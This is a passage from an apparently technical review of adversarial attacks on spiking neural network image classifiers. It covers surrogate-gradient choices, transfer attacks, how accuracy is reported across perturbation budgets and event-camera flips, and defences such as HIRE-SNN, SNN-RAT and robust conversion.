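| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 41.7% | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 90.2% | 85.1% | 43.8% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 21.8% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 83.5% | 83.0% | 67.4% |

The arctangent is the safest choice. It is the best or within a percentage point of the best in each CIFAR-10 column, and second on ImageNet. The worst choice depends on the network. The fast sigmoid nearly fails on the directly trained VGG-16 but succeeds on 83.5% of images against the converted one. The piecewise-exponential function fails on both VGG networks but is the best on both ImageNet networks. On one of these, its success rate at the smallest budget is 70.4%, compared with 67.8% for the arctangent and 35.1% for the rectangle.

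The flat functions' failures on the VGG networks fit the example above, but their success on ImageNet does not, so flatness alone cannot explain the results. The number of time steps may contribute. The directly trained VGG-16 runs for 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and the SEW ResNet for 4, so errors have more steps to build up in the VGG-16. Skip connections may also help by giving the gradient routes around some of the spiking layers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

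On the VGG-16 trained directly on CIFAR-100, attacks using the fast sigmoid succeed 17.8% of the time at the smallest budget, 16.6% at the next, and 19.7% at the largest, which is five times the smallest. This is a warning sign of a weak attack, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get worse as ε grows. With the arctangent, success on the same network rises from 61.8% to 99.0%. Anyone who had tried only the fast sigmoid would have thought this undefended network was robust.

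The appendix of an earlier version of the paper mislabels robust accuracy as "attack success rate". For the directly trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it lists values that fall from 59.9% to 4.6% with the arctangent and from 96.3% to 74.1% with the fast sigmoid. A reader who took these for success rates would mistake the strongest attack for the weakest.

The latest version corrects the tables and also changes many of the CIFAR numbers. Converted to accuracy, the figures for that network are now 66.7% to 5.4% and 95.6% to 82.6%, which supports the same conclusion. The change is much larger for the SEW ResNet on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.031, where accuracy under the piecewise-exponential attack was 61.9% in the earlier version and is 0.9% in the latest. (The latest text also gives the arctangent's success on the directly trained VGG-16 as 64.6%, but the table has 94.6%, which fits the trend across budgets.)

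### Fitting the function to the network

If the best function depends on the network, an attacker could set the function's shape from a measurement of the network. Lun and colleagues do this with their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG). They designed it for an attacker who has obtained a chip and knows the network's weights and layers, but not the surrogate gradient used in training, because a finished network does not store it.

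The method asks how much a spike would change if its potential U moved up or down by a random amount. Let h be 1 when its argument is at least zero and 0 otherwise, let σ be the standard deviation of the potentials, and draw z from a standard normal distribution. The estimated slope for one draw is:

z·[h(U + zσ − θ) − h(U − zσ − θ)] / (2σ)

This is zero unless the random movement is large enough to cross the threshold. Averaged over all draws, it becomes a bell curve centred on the threshold:

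e^(−(U − θ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The attacker measures σ while the network runs. The curve is low and wide when the potentials are widely spread, and becomes taller and narrower as they get closer together. The derivation assumes that U is close to the average potential, but most neurons fire much less than half the time, so the average lies below the threshold. Lun and colleagues correct for this by moving the curve's centre up by 0.5σ, which gives more weight to neurons above the threshold.

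The test used six spiking ResNet-18 networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different function and attacked with FGSM at 8/255. The table shows the range of attack success rates across these networks.

| Function used for the attack | Lowest success | Highest success |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 0.5 either side of the threshold | 21.0% | 29.3% |
| Triangle | 36.3% | 51.4% |
| Rectangle, 1 either side | 44.5% | 60.6% |
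| Rectangle, 2 either side | 50.7% | 73.0% |
| Arctangent | 59.4% | 68.6% |
| PDSG | 79.6% | 84.7% |

The three rectangles differ only in width, and the wider ones did better on all six networks. Vanishing gradients were the bigger problem in this setting. Knowing the training function did not help much. The triangle had its lowest score, 36.3%, on the network trained with it, where PDSG reached 79.8%.

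These differences are larger with FGSM than with an attack that takes several steps. For the network trained with the middle rectangle, PGD at 8/255 succeeds on 99.8% of images with the training function and on 100% with PDSG, compared with 52.4% and 79.6% for FGSM. With several steps, the attack can recover from a poor start as long as the gradients are roughly right.

### Gradients from firing rates

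Bu, Ding and colleagues, in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, avoid differentiating individual spikes. To check whether spike order matters, they first shuffled each neuron's output randomly over the time steps, which keeps the number of spikes but destroys their timing. The accuracy of a directly trained VGG-11 fell only from 93.03% to 92.55% on CIFAR-10, and even on event-camera data it fell only from 77.0% to 75.4%, so these networks store most of their information in spike counts.

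Their attack, rate gradient approximation (RGA), therefore treats each neuron as a function from its average input I to its firing rate r, and needs only the slope of that function. With a constant input, a neuron without a leak fires at a rate of I/θ, up to one spike per step. The slope would then be zero for every input above θ, which in practice would silence many neurons that still respond to changes. Bu and colleagues stretch the sloping part to twice the width:

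∂r/∂I = 1/(2θ) if 0 ≤ I ≤ 2θ, otherwise 0

A leaky neuron needs a correction for weak inputs. If it keeps 0.9 of its potential at each step and has a threshold of 1, a constant input below 0.1 never makes it fire, because the potential levels off before reaching the threshold. The attack uses a slope of 0.2 for inputs in this range, about 0.52 for inputs from 0.1 to 2, and zero elsewhere.

Inputs with the same average can make a neuron fire different numbers of spikes. Suppose a neuron with no leak fires when its potential reaches a threshold of 1, then subtracts 1 from that potential. The inputs (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 1, −1) all average 0.5 per step, but they produce two, one and three spikes respectively. In *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024) use a method called HART that keeps some of this timing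 information.

HART computes a surrogate gradient from the actual potential at each time step, as ordinary backpropagation does, but cuts the links that carry the gradient from one step to the next. It then averages the results over the steps and passes the average back to the previous layer. An adjustable parameter changes the shape of the surrogate gradient, which controls how much the steps can differ. In white-box FGSM attacks on a leaky VGG-11, the success rate was 89.9% with ordinary gradients, 94.4% with RGA and 97.2% with HART.

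The same experiments include a cruder shortcut, which computes the gradient as if the SNN were the conventional network it approximates. Attacks using this gradient succeeded on 70.6% of images with FGSM but only 55.3% with PGD. PGD takes more steps than FGSM, which normally helps an attack, so the drop suggests that the gradients are poor.

The ranking of these methods is less settled than any one paper suggests. Lun and colleagues report that FGSM at 8/255 on their own VGG-11 succeeded 45.4% of the time with ordinary gradients, 37.0% with RGA, 38.9% with HART and 82.7% with PDSG. RGA and HART, the two older methods, did worse than the gradients they were meant to improve. On a spiking transformer for ImageNet, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images with ordinary gradients and on 2.8% with RGA.

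The networks differ in ways that could explain this. Those attacked by Lun and colleagues run for 4 steps and keep half of their potential at each step, whereas the RGA experiments mostly used 8 or 16 steps and a weaker leak. With 4 steps, a firing rate can take only five values, and Hao and colleagues argue that timing matters more when there are fewer steps or a stronger leak. PDSG is not always the most effective method either. Against the same VGG-11 at 2/255, PGD succeeded on 48.1% of images with HART and 39.2% with PDSG. Trying several methods would be more sensible than relying on the newest.

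### Do better gradients on the substitute transfer better?

A transfer attacker never has to guess the target's surrogate gradient, because the attacker owns the substitute, knows how it was trained, and can change its backward function freely. For each image, the attacker can craft one perturbation with the arctangent, another with PDSG and a third with HART, then send whichever raises the substitute's loss most. This takes computing time but no queries to the target. If the attack has a very low success rate on an undefended substitute, the attacker can therefore find and fix the fault before sending anything.

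The improvement may not carry over to the target model. The seven-function experiment used only white-box attacks, and PDSG also assumes a white-box threat model. Xu and colleagues chose the arctangent for their later transfer tests because it had done best in white-box attacks. They had not compared how well the functions transferred.

Bu and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they ran black-box attacks with both ordinary and rate-based gradients. The table shows success rates on the target at a perturbation size of 8/255, for leaky neurons and 8 time steps. PGD took five steps of 2/255.

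| Target | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, rate-based | PGD, ordinary | PGD, rate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 73.4% | 77.3% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 80.1% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 84.3% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 81.2% | 87.6% | 95.3% |

Rate-based gradients raise FGSM transfer in every row of the table. With PGD, they clearly help on ResNet-17 but not on VGG-11. The largest drop with PGD, on the CIFAR-10 VGG-11, is about 35 images out of some 9,300, and training another substitute could easily reverse it. On event-camera data, FGSM did slightly worse with rate-based gradients, at 47.9% compared with 48.5%.

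The white-box results gave no reason to expect the 5.5-point gain in transfer success on ResNet-17. With full access to the CIFAR-10 network, PGD already succeeded on 99.9% of images using ordinary gradients, which left almost no room for improvement. Averaging over time may explain the gain by removing details of spike timing that are specific to the substitute, but the experiment doesn't test this.

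White-box and black-box success can also change by different amounts when the attacker runs the network for more time steps. On a VGG-11 without a leak, Bu and colleagues doubled the number of time steps used to craft FGSM examples but kept the target's the same. With ordinary gradients, white-box success fell only from 86.3% to 86.1%, while black-box success fell from 68.0% to 64.8%. With rate-based gradients, black-box success rose slightly, from 73.3% to 73.6%.

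These results are good evidence that the gradient method can affect transfer, but weak evidence about how much it would help an ordinary attacker. The paper's main text defines the black-box attacker only as someone with basic information about the model, and does not describe the substitute. Success rates above 90% suggest that the substitute was closely related to the target. The experiment also compares two ways of running the backward pass, not the surrogate shapes that made a large difference in white-box attacks. Measuring the effect of those shapes on transfer would require keeping one spiking substitute and one target fixed, changing only the surrogate function, and counting errors on both models.

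## How is accuracy compared across perturbation budgets?

Researchers can compare accuracy more fully by repeating a transfer attack at several perturbation budgets instead of one. They plot the target's accuracy against the budget ε, with one curve for the vanilla baseline and one for the defended network. Each curve's value at ε = 0 is that network's accuracy on clean images.

The numbers below are invented. Both networks receive the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, altered on the same substitute.

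| Network | ε = 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 93% | 78% | 55% | 34% | 20% |
| Defended | 88% | 82% | 73% | 62% | 50% |

With no perturbation, the vanilla network is 5 points more accurate than the defended network. Between 0 and 2/255, the vanilla network loses 7.5 points for each extra 1/255 and the defended network loses 3, so the vanilla network's lead shrinks by 4.5 points per 1/255 and disappears near 1.1/255. This estimate assumes that accuracy changes linearly between measured points. To locate the crossing properly, the researcher would also have to run the attack at 1/255.

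### How the choice of summary changes the result

Papers often reduce a curve to one or two numbers. All of these describe the same invented experiment:

| Summary | Vanilla | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93% | 88% |
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 20% | 50% |
| Mean accuracy from 0 to 8/255 | 55.9% | 71.5% |
| Mean accuracy from 0 to 2/255 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| Attack success rate at 8/255 | 78% | 43% |
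| Budget at which accuracy falls to 50% | 4.5/255 | 8/255 |

Each mean is the area under the accuracy curve divided by the width of the budget range, so the two end points get half the weight of the others. The defended network is right 2.5 times as often as the baseline at 8/255, but only 1.3 times as often when averaged over the whole range. From 0 to 2/255, the baseline is very slightly better on average. How good the defence looks therefore depends on which budgets are reported.

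How often attacks happen partly determines which summary matters. If a fraction q of all inputs are adversarial examples at 8/255 and the rest are clean, overall accuracy is (93 − 73q)% for the vanilla network and (88 − 38q)% for the defended one. These are equal when q is 1/7. When q is smaller, the defence causes more errors than it prevents, although the network's owner may still want it if errors under attack do much more harm than ordinary ones.

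### Converting between accuracy and success rate

If researchers count success only among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the conversion is:

success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

For the vanilla network at 8/255, this gives (93 − 20)/93, or 78%, and for the defended network (88 − 50)/88, or 43%. If the count includes every image, the error rates are 80% and 50%. The formula assumes that images the network got wrong before the attack stay wrong afterwards, which is nearly always a safe approximation.

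Converting an attack success rate into accuracy under attack requires the clean accuracy, so a success rate published without it reveals little about how accurate the network is. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation budget, and the attack success rate against it is always 0%.

The problem also affects real comparisons. Lun and colleagues attacked two spiking ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with white-box PGD at 2/255, using their own surrogate gradient. The success rate was 10.7% on an adversarially trained network and 8.2% on one with Poisson coding, which makes the Poisson network look slightly more robust. But their clean accuracies were 90.65% and 76.98%. If the success rates count only initially correct images, the robust accuracies are about 81% and 71%, so the adversarially trained network is ahead by 10 points. (With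 Poisson coding the conversion is rougher, because the network can get the same clean image right on one run and wrong on the next.)

Mixing the two measures in one table causes worse problems. In an earlier version of their paper, Xu and colleagues list CIFAR-100 transfer rates from a directly trained spiking ResNet to a large vision transformer as 14.0% with FGSM, 16.9% with PGD, 22.0% with MIM and 74.3% with Auto-PGD. The Auto-PGD table also gives 0% for the spiking ResNet attacked with its own examples, where PGD succeeds on 99.8% of images. The Auto-PGD figures are therefore almost certainly accuracies, which would make the 74.3% a success rate of 25.7%, close to the other three. The paper's summary table takes the highest of the listed values, so it shows 74.3% for this pair of networks even though few examples transferred between them.

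### Units and normalisation

Multiplying a budget on the 0 to 1 scale by 255 converts it to units of 1/255. The common value 0.031 becomes 7.9/255, slightly less than 8/255, which is 0.0314. The difference rarely matters unless the attacker saves the examples as image files, which store only whole steps of 1/255. A strict limit of 0.031 then allows seven steps, not eight. The smallest budget in the surrogate-gradient experiments of Xu and colleagues, 0.0062, allows only one.

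Input normalisation can cause a much larger error. Many image classifiers first subtract an average m from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation s:

x_norm = (x − m) / s

Changing x_norm by ε changes the pixel by only s·ε. If s is 0.25, an attack that adds 0.031 after normalisation changes the pixel by 0.0078, or about 2/255, but the result would still be plotted at 8/255. In the invented example, this mistake would stretch both curves horizontally by a factor of four. Accuracy at a nominal 8/255 would then be 78% instead of 20% for the baseline, and 82% instead of 50% for the defended network. If the mistake affected only the defended network, it would appear to have 82% accuracy where the baseline had 20%.

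Normalisation also changes the valid range of pixel values. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.25, the range 0 to 1 becomes −2 to 2. Attack code that clips normalised values to between 0 and 1 would force every pixel to between 50% and 75% of full brightness. This change would far exceed the budget and make the attack look stronger than it is.

The simplest way to avoid both errors is to make normalisation the network's first layer, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values. This also helps when the substitute and the target use different values of m and s. A researcher can check any finished attack by finding the largest difference in a single pixel value between the altered images and the originals.

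(The word "normalise" also has a harmless meaning. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, use it for dividing pixel values by 255, which only puts them on the 0 to 1 scale.)

### Keeping the rest of the attack the same

The substitute, the attack, its number of steps and the test images should stay the same at every ε and for both networks being compared. Otherwise, differences in accuracy along a curve or between two curves could come from changes in the test rather than from ε or the defence.

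An attack's step size can be too large or too small for the perturbation budget ε. Xu and colleagues used a PGD step of 0.01 at ε = 0.031, but at ε = 0.0062 that step would exceed the whole budget, leaving little room to refine the result. Bu and colleagues used five steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 10/255 and so could not use all of a 16/255 budget. One sensible rule is to fix the number of steps and make each step the same fraction of ε, such as a quarter.

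Testing both networks on the full test set, or on one fixed random sample from it, works well. If each network is tested only on the images it classified correctly, the two are tested on different images. In the invented example, the share of clean images that both networks classify correctly could be anywhere from 81% to 88%. Comparing the networks only on those shared images is fair, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the defence loses on clean images.

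For spiking networks, the comparison also depends on the substitute's number of time steps. Xu and colleagues used a converted spiking ResNet as a substitute and found that its examples fooled a directly trained VGG-16 on 25.5% of images with 5 time steps and 38.8% with 10. A researcher who changed the substitute's time steps between testing the baseline and the defended network could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of the defence.

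### Should the curve always fall?

The attacker should compute new examples at each budget. PGD at 8/255 searches for a high-loss point within that distance of the original image. Shrinking the resulting perturbation to a quarter of its size keeps it within a 2/255 budget, but probably gives a weak example, because the slopes of the loss near the original image can have different signs from those further out. Reusing 2/255 examples at 8/255 would leave most of the budget unused. FGSM perturbations can be rescaled, because ε only sets the length of the method's single step.

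Accuracy under the best possible attack can never rise as ε grows, but it can under real attacks. Suppose raising a pixel by 0.02 makes one neuron fire and causes an error, while raising it by 0.03 makes a second neuron fire and restores the right answer. FGSM would then succeed at ε = 0.02 and fail at ε = 0.03. A transferred attack can also fail at the larger ε because the attacker optimises the perturbation for the substitute, and part of it may not work on the target.

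A small rise in accuracy as ε grows may be due to chance or overshooting. A long flat stretch or a large rise more likely means that the attack is weak. To prevent rises in the curve, an evaluation can count an image as misclassified at ε if any adversarial example with a perturbation of that size or smaller fooled the target. The new curve describes an attacker who may try several versions of each image, and it can hide a faulty attack, so the original curve should appear beside it.

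Because accuracy is expected to fall steadily as the budget grows, a value that breaks the pattern can also reveal a printing error. The earlier version of the paper by Xu and colleagues lists one network's accuracy at five increasing budgets as 95.1%, 8.72%, 80.1%, 73.3% and 65.4%. The second value is surely 87.2% with a misplaced decimal point. The network was tested on 1,000 images, so its accuracy must be a multiple of 0.1%, which 8.72% is not. By the same reasoning, a 7.28% elsewhere should be 72.8%, and a 0.155% measured on 2,000 ImageNet images should be 1.55%.

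### Sampling error and seeds

An accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, this is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±3 points. The interval is about ±1 point on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and about ±10 points on 100 images.

In the invented example, the 30-point gap at 8/255 is much larger than this error. The 4-point gap at 2/255 is less certain. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives an interval of 3.5 points either way, which only just excludes zero. Because both networks were tested on the same images, the researcher can estimate the gap more precisely by counting the images that only one network classified correctly. If the defended network alone was right on 100 images and the vanilla network alone on 60, the gap is still 40 images, or 4 points, but the interval narrows to about 2.5 points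 either way.

These intervals cover only the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from another seed gives a different curve. Suppose three vanilla networks, identical except for their seeds, score 17%, 20% and 26% at 8/255. The 9-point spread is larger than the sampling error, and testing on more images would not reduce it. The substitute's seed matters too, because a seed that leads to weak attacks can make every target look robust.

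A reasonable minimum might be three substitutes, three vanilla targets and three defended targets. At each budget, the attacker crafts one set of examples per substitute and sends it to all six targets, so most of the extra computation is in training. This gives nine results per budget for each kind of target, but they are not independent, because they share three substitutes and three targets.

Published comparisons often don't show how much results vary between random seeds. Lun and colleagues set the seed to 0 in all their experiments. Xue and colleagues trained each of their networks 100 times with different seeds, but combined the 100 versions into one classifier by majority vote, so their curves don't show how much the individual networks varied.

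### Which substitute is fair to both networks?

An ordinary, undefended substitute resembles the vanilla baseline, so its gradients may match the baseline's better than the defended network's. The defended network would then have higher accuracy under attack even if well-chosen examples could fool it just as easily.

Xue and colleagues' experiment has this difficulty. They study a small network that learns without gradients, by trying changes to its weights and keeping those that reduce errors. It isn't a spiking network, but its neurons have the same kind of hard threshold and output only +1 or −1. They compare it with a binarised network and a conventional network with smooth (sigmoid) neurons, on the task of telling CIFAR-10's first two classes apart. For each target, they train a substitute on the target's answers, starting from 200 images, and plot the target's accuracy at a series of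 budgets. At ε = 0.125, or 32/255, accuracy is close to 0% for the conventional and binarised networks and 40% for the threshold network.

Adding random noise of the same typical size as the attack's perturbation to the images barely affects any of the networks up to 0.125. This control shows that the attack works because of the perturbation's direction. Under attack, even the best of the three networks scores below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

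The substitute in this experiment was a sigmoid network, the same general kind as the conventional target. When Xue and colleagues then compared their threshold network with two convolutional ones, they used a convolutional substitute, which again resembled the competitors. The threshold network was more accurate at the larger budgets in both experiments, by about 11 points at 0.125 in the second. Some of that lead may come from the substitute being less similar to the threshold network than to its competitors. They also ran query-based attacks, which need no substitute, and these usually needed larger changes to fool the threshold network than the network it was compared with. But they report this for only five images, and on one of them the two networks were about equal.

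In Xu and colleagues' transfer experiments, changing the substitute model reverses a ranking. The table gives success rates at a perturbation budget of 0.031 on two converted SNNs with 10 time steps.

| Substitute | Spiking VGG-16 | Spiking ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional VGG-16 | 98.6% | 82.5% |
| Conventional ResNet | 74.0% | 99.1% |

The spiking ResNet appears more robust than the VGG when only the first substitute is used, but less robust when only the second is used. This is an extreme case, because converted SNNs are especially vulnerable to attacks crafted on their conventional counterparts. A directly trained spiking VGG-16 was about equally vulnerable to both substitutes, at 65.4% and 67.2%.

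Three main designs address this. In a shared design, one substitute attacks both networks, so both receive identical images. This represents an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. In a matched design, the attacker trains a separate substitute for each network in the same way as that network, including any defence, but from a different seed. In a worst-case design, several substitutes attack each network and the most damaging result counts. The next table extends the example at 8/255, and its accuracies are also invented.

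| Substitute | Vanilla target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the defence | 20% | 50% |
| Trained with the defence | 41% | 36% |
| Conventional network | 27% | 44% |
| All three, image by image | 14% | 29% |

The defence raises accuracy by 30 points against the undefended substitute but lowers it by 5 against the defended one. The matched comparison uses 20% from the first row and 36% from the second, a gain of 16 points. In the last row, an image counts as correct only if the target classifies all three altered versions correctly, and the gain is 15 points. This is stricter than taking the lowest of the three accuracies (20% and 36%), because different substitutes can fool the target on different images.

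Training the substitute with the target's defence does not guarantee a stronger attack. If the defence makes gradients uninformative, it will do so in the substitute too, and an undefended substitute may then work better. This is a good reason to include both substitutes in a worst-case pool. The pool has to be the same for both targets, since adding a substitute can lower the worst-case accuracy but never raise it.

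Even a large pool of substitutes can omit the most effective one. Xu and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 network with adversarial examples made on eleven others. The directly trained spiking VGG-16 misclassified between 7.3% and 67.2% of them, depending on the substitute. The directly trained spiking ResNet never misclassified more than 15.3%, but its eleven substitutes did not include another directly trained spiking ResNet with a different seed. Its low error rate may reflect the choice of substitutes as much as the network's robustness.

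### Budgets for event-camera data

SNNs often receive event-camera data as binary cells, each recording whether a pixel reported a particular kind of change during a time interval. A cell can only flip between 0 and 1, so a limit of 8/255 per cell would rule out every change. Researchers instead limit the number or share of flipped cells and plot accuracy against that limit.

Lun and colleagues (CVPR 2025) report that their sparse dynamic attack achieves 82% success on CIFAR10-DVS while changing 0.24% of the pixels. The attack is white-box, so the 82% does not measure transfer.

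The attack computes the gradient and keeps the cells where the one available flip should help. It takes the cells with the largest gradients and runs the network to test each flip separately, because the gradient can't reliably predict the effect of a jump as large as 0 to 1. It applies the flips that work and repeats until the network makes an error. Then it sorts the flips by their effect and undoes as many of the weakest as it can while the network still makes the error.

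The 0.24% is a cap. Each recording has 10 frames of 128 by 128 pixels, with separate channels for brightening and darkening, which makes 327,680 cells, and the cap was fewer than 800 flips. The result is one point on a short curve:

| Limit on flipped cells | Share of cells | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 0.06% | 38% |
| Under 800 | 0.24% | 82% |
| No limit | – | 100% |

Without a limit, the median was 303 flips. An attack like this one, which searches for the smallest change that works, can give the whole curve from a single run, because the researcher can record how many flips each image needed and count the images that fall within any limit. The 82% comes from 100 correctly classified recordings, so it is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way. Lun and colleagues got 78% when they used the surrogate gradient from training instead of their own, a difference of only four recordings.

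Percentages are harder to compare when the number of cells differs. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, search directly for a pattern of flips. They give every cell a probability of flipping, flip those above 0.5, and use the target's own gradients to adjust the probabilities, so this too is a white-box attack. On DVS Gesture, a set of event-camera recordings of hand and arm movements, they report 100% success with 0.0018% of cells flipped, and compare this with SpikeFool, an earlier attack. Their own input has one time step per millisecond, while the SpikeFool figures come from recordings grouped into a tenth as many steps. Multiplying each percentage by the number of cells gives the approximate number of flips:

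| Attack | Success rate | Share flipped | Cells in the input | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeFool, most successful setting | 100% | 0.0065% | 4,751,360 | 309 |
| SpikeFool, sparsest setting | 97.6% | 0.0024% | 4,751,360 | 114 |
| Raptis and Stratigopoulos | 100% | 0.0018% | 47,513,600 | 855 |

On this dataset, the attack with the smallest percentage makes the most flips, so the percentages alone don't support the claim that Raptis and Stratigopoulos's attack changes less. They point out that their search space is larger, which makes the problem harder. The flip counts are also not perfectly comparable, because one flip in a grouped recording can represent several original events. On an event-camera version of MNIST, their attack does use fewer flips, about 212 compared with 256 for the SpikeFool setting with the fewest.

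Results also depend on the target. When Lun and colleagues ran SpikeFool on DVS Gesture against their own network, with 10 frames per recording, it succeeded only 69% of the time and flipped 2,762 cells on average.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also built universal patterns, each a single set of flips meant to work on any input. These succeeded on 78% to 88% of inputs across three datasets but needed many more changes. On DVS Gesture, a universal pattern flipped about 37,500 cells, or 0.079% of the total. They computed each pattern from the dataset used to train and validate the network. Given the number of inputs they tested, most must have come from the training data, so success on new recordings could be lower.

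Expressing the budget as a share of cells can also make a noticeable change look tiny, because most cells in an event recording are empty. If a recording with 47.5 million cells contained 50,000 spikes, 1,000 flips would be 0.002% of the cells but equal to 2% of the spikes. Some earlier attacks set their budget as a fraction of the spikes for this or a similar reason. Reporting the numbers of flips, cells and original spikes would let readers convert between these measures.

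Some experiments keep the number of events in each cell instead of reducing it to 0 or 1, and then apply an ordinary per-value budget. Lun and colleagues do this on CIFAR10-DVS at 2/255 and 8/255. Unless the counts are rescaled first, a change of 8/255 is about 3% of an event, which no camera could record. The resulting accuracy curve can still compare two networks under the same mathematical test, but it does not measure how many false events an attacker would have to create.

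## How do published defences compare with the vanilla baseline?

Published defences usually make an SNN more accurate under attack than its baseline, but most lower its accuracy on clean images by between half a point and five points. At 8/255, many defended networks still misclassify most attacked images. Readers cannot rank the defences by comparing gains across papers, because the papers use different substitutes, networks and baselines, and some of the evidence comes only from white-box attacks.

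### HIRE-SNN: crafted noise across time steps

An early defence for deep SNNs came from Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021), in *HIRE-SNN*. In ordinary training with direct coding, the network receives the same image at every time step. HIRE-SNN divides the time steps into periods, normally two, and changes the image between them. After each period, the training program updates the weights and also computes the slope of the loss for every pixel. It uses these slopes to update the noise κ that it adds to the image in the next period:

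κ_new = clip(κ + ε_s·sign(∇L), −ε_t, ε_t)

In the main experiments, the step ε_s and the limit ε_t had the same value, which was 0.013 for a small network called VGG5. Suppose a pixel of 0.500 starts with noise of +0.013, so the network receives 0.513 for the first three time steps. If a higher pixel value would raise the loss, the network receives 0.513 again because the noise is already at its limit. If a lower value would raise the loss, the noise drops to zero and the network receives 0.500.

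HIRE-SNN uses a mild form of adversarial training. The noise in the first period comes from the previous batch of images, so only the noise in the second period includes a step computed on the current batch. The noise limits ranged from 0.008 to 0.025 (about 2/255 to 6.4/255), below the 8/255 used in the tests. However, HIRE-SNN adds no training time, because it runs the same number of time steps as ordinary training, and it needs up to 25% less memory.

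The direction of the noise matters. When Kundu and colleagues trained with random Gaussian noise of the same typical size instead, accuracy under attack barely improved over ordinary training.

In the transfer attack, the vanilla and HIRE-SNN networks each had their own substitute, which was the same model trained from another seed. Under PGD with seven steps at 8/255, HIRE-SNN raised accuracy over the vanilla baseline from 6.7% to 14.9% on the CIFAR-10 VGG5, and from 6.2% to 16.1% on a CIFAR-100 VGG11. Under FGSM, it raised accuracy from 38.3% to 42.1% on the VGG5 and from 19.0% to 29.1% on the VGG11.

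The vanilla SNN was a weak baseline on CIFAR-100. An undefended conventional VGG11 kept 15.3% accuracy under transferred PGD, so HIRE-SNN did little more there than bring the SNN up to the level of a conventional network. On VGG5, HIRE-SNN outperformed the conventional network by 8.5 points.

HIRE-SNN normally trains each layer's threshold and leak along with the weights. When both were fixed, VGG5's accuracy under transferred PGD was 21.9% with HIRE-SNN and 8.8% with ordinary training. This 13-point gain is larger than the 8-point gain when they were trained, and Kundu and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

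### SNN-RAT: limiting how far a change can grow

Ding and colleagues introduced SNN-RAT in 2022, and later papers often compare their own defences with it. It combines adversarial training with a limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the layer can amplify a change in its input. The limit matters because amplification multiplies across layers. If each of 11 layers could amplify a change by a factor of 1.5, the change could grow 86-fold.

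SNN-RAT penalises weight matrices that are far from orthogonal, since an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths. This doesn't give an exact guarantee for a spiking network, because a tiny change in a neuron's potential can still produce a whole extra spike.

Ding and colleagues trained their network on single-step adversarial examples with a budget of 2/255. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2023), they reported 21.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD with seven steps at 8/255. Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced this figure with the released network, but accuracy fell to 13.47% when they varied the attack's surrogate gradient.

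When used without adversarial training, the weight penalty is called REG. Jiang and colleagues use REG as their baseline without adversarial training and SNN-RAT with it, so their gains measure what a new method adds to an existing defence.

### Robust conversion

Özdenizci and Legenstein start from a different problem. Adversarial training of an SNN is slow, because each attack step has to run backwards through every time step, and they found that it became unstable with budgets above 2/255. Conventional networks have neither difficulty. Their method therefore does most of the adversarial training before conversion:

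1. Train a conventional network on adversarial examples.
2. Copy its weights into an SNN, along with the learned scaling and shifting values of its normalisation layers.
3. Run training images through the SNN and set each layer's threshold near the top of the range of inputs its neurons receive, then lower all the thresholds by a constant factor so that more spikes get through.
4. Fine-tune the weights and thresholds together, using single-step adversarial examples at 2/255.

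The fine-tuning loss is the usual classification loss on the clean image plus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's outputs for the adversarial and clean images. The divergence is zero when the outputs are identical. Suppose the network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the adversarial one. The classification loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. With β = 2, the value used for CIFAR-10, the divergence adds 0.62 to the total. The predicted class is the same for both images, but the loss still trains the network to make its two outputs more similar.

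Both stages of the defence improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, the converted VGG11 kept 13.18% accuracy under white-box PGD with 20 steps at 8/255, compared with 6.70% for an SNN trained from scratch with the same loss and 11.51% with thresholds fixed during fine-tuning. Training the conventional network at 8/255 instead of 2/255, with a larger β, raised accuracy to 26.90%.

For these white-box figures, Özdenizci and Legenstein repeated each attack with 19 versions of the backward pass, including 16 surrogate gradients of different shapes and widths. They counted an image as correct only if the network correctly classified every resulting adversarial image. With only the surrogate gradient from training, PGD would have left the same network with 37.42% accuracy instead of 13.18%.

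The transfer attacks used two substitutes, an SNN converted from the same conventional network as the target but fine-tuned with a different seed, and the conventional network itself. Both share weights with the target's starting point, which makes transfer easier.

The comparison network starts from a conventional network with ordinary training but goes through the same adversarial fine-tuning, so it is not a vanilla SNN. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

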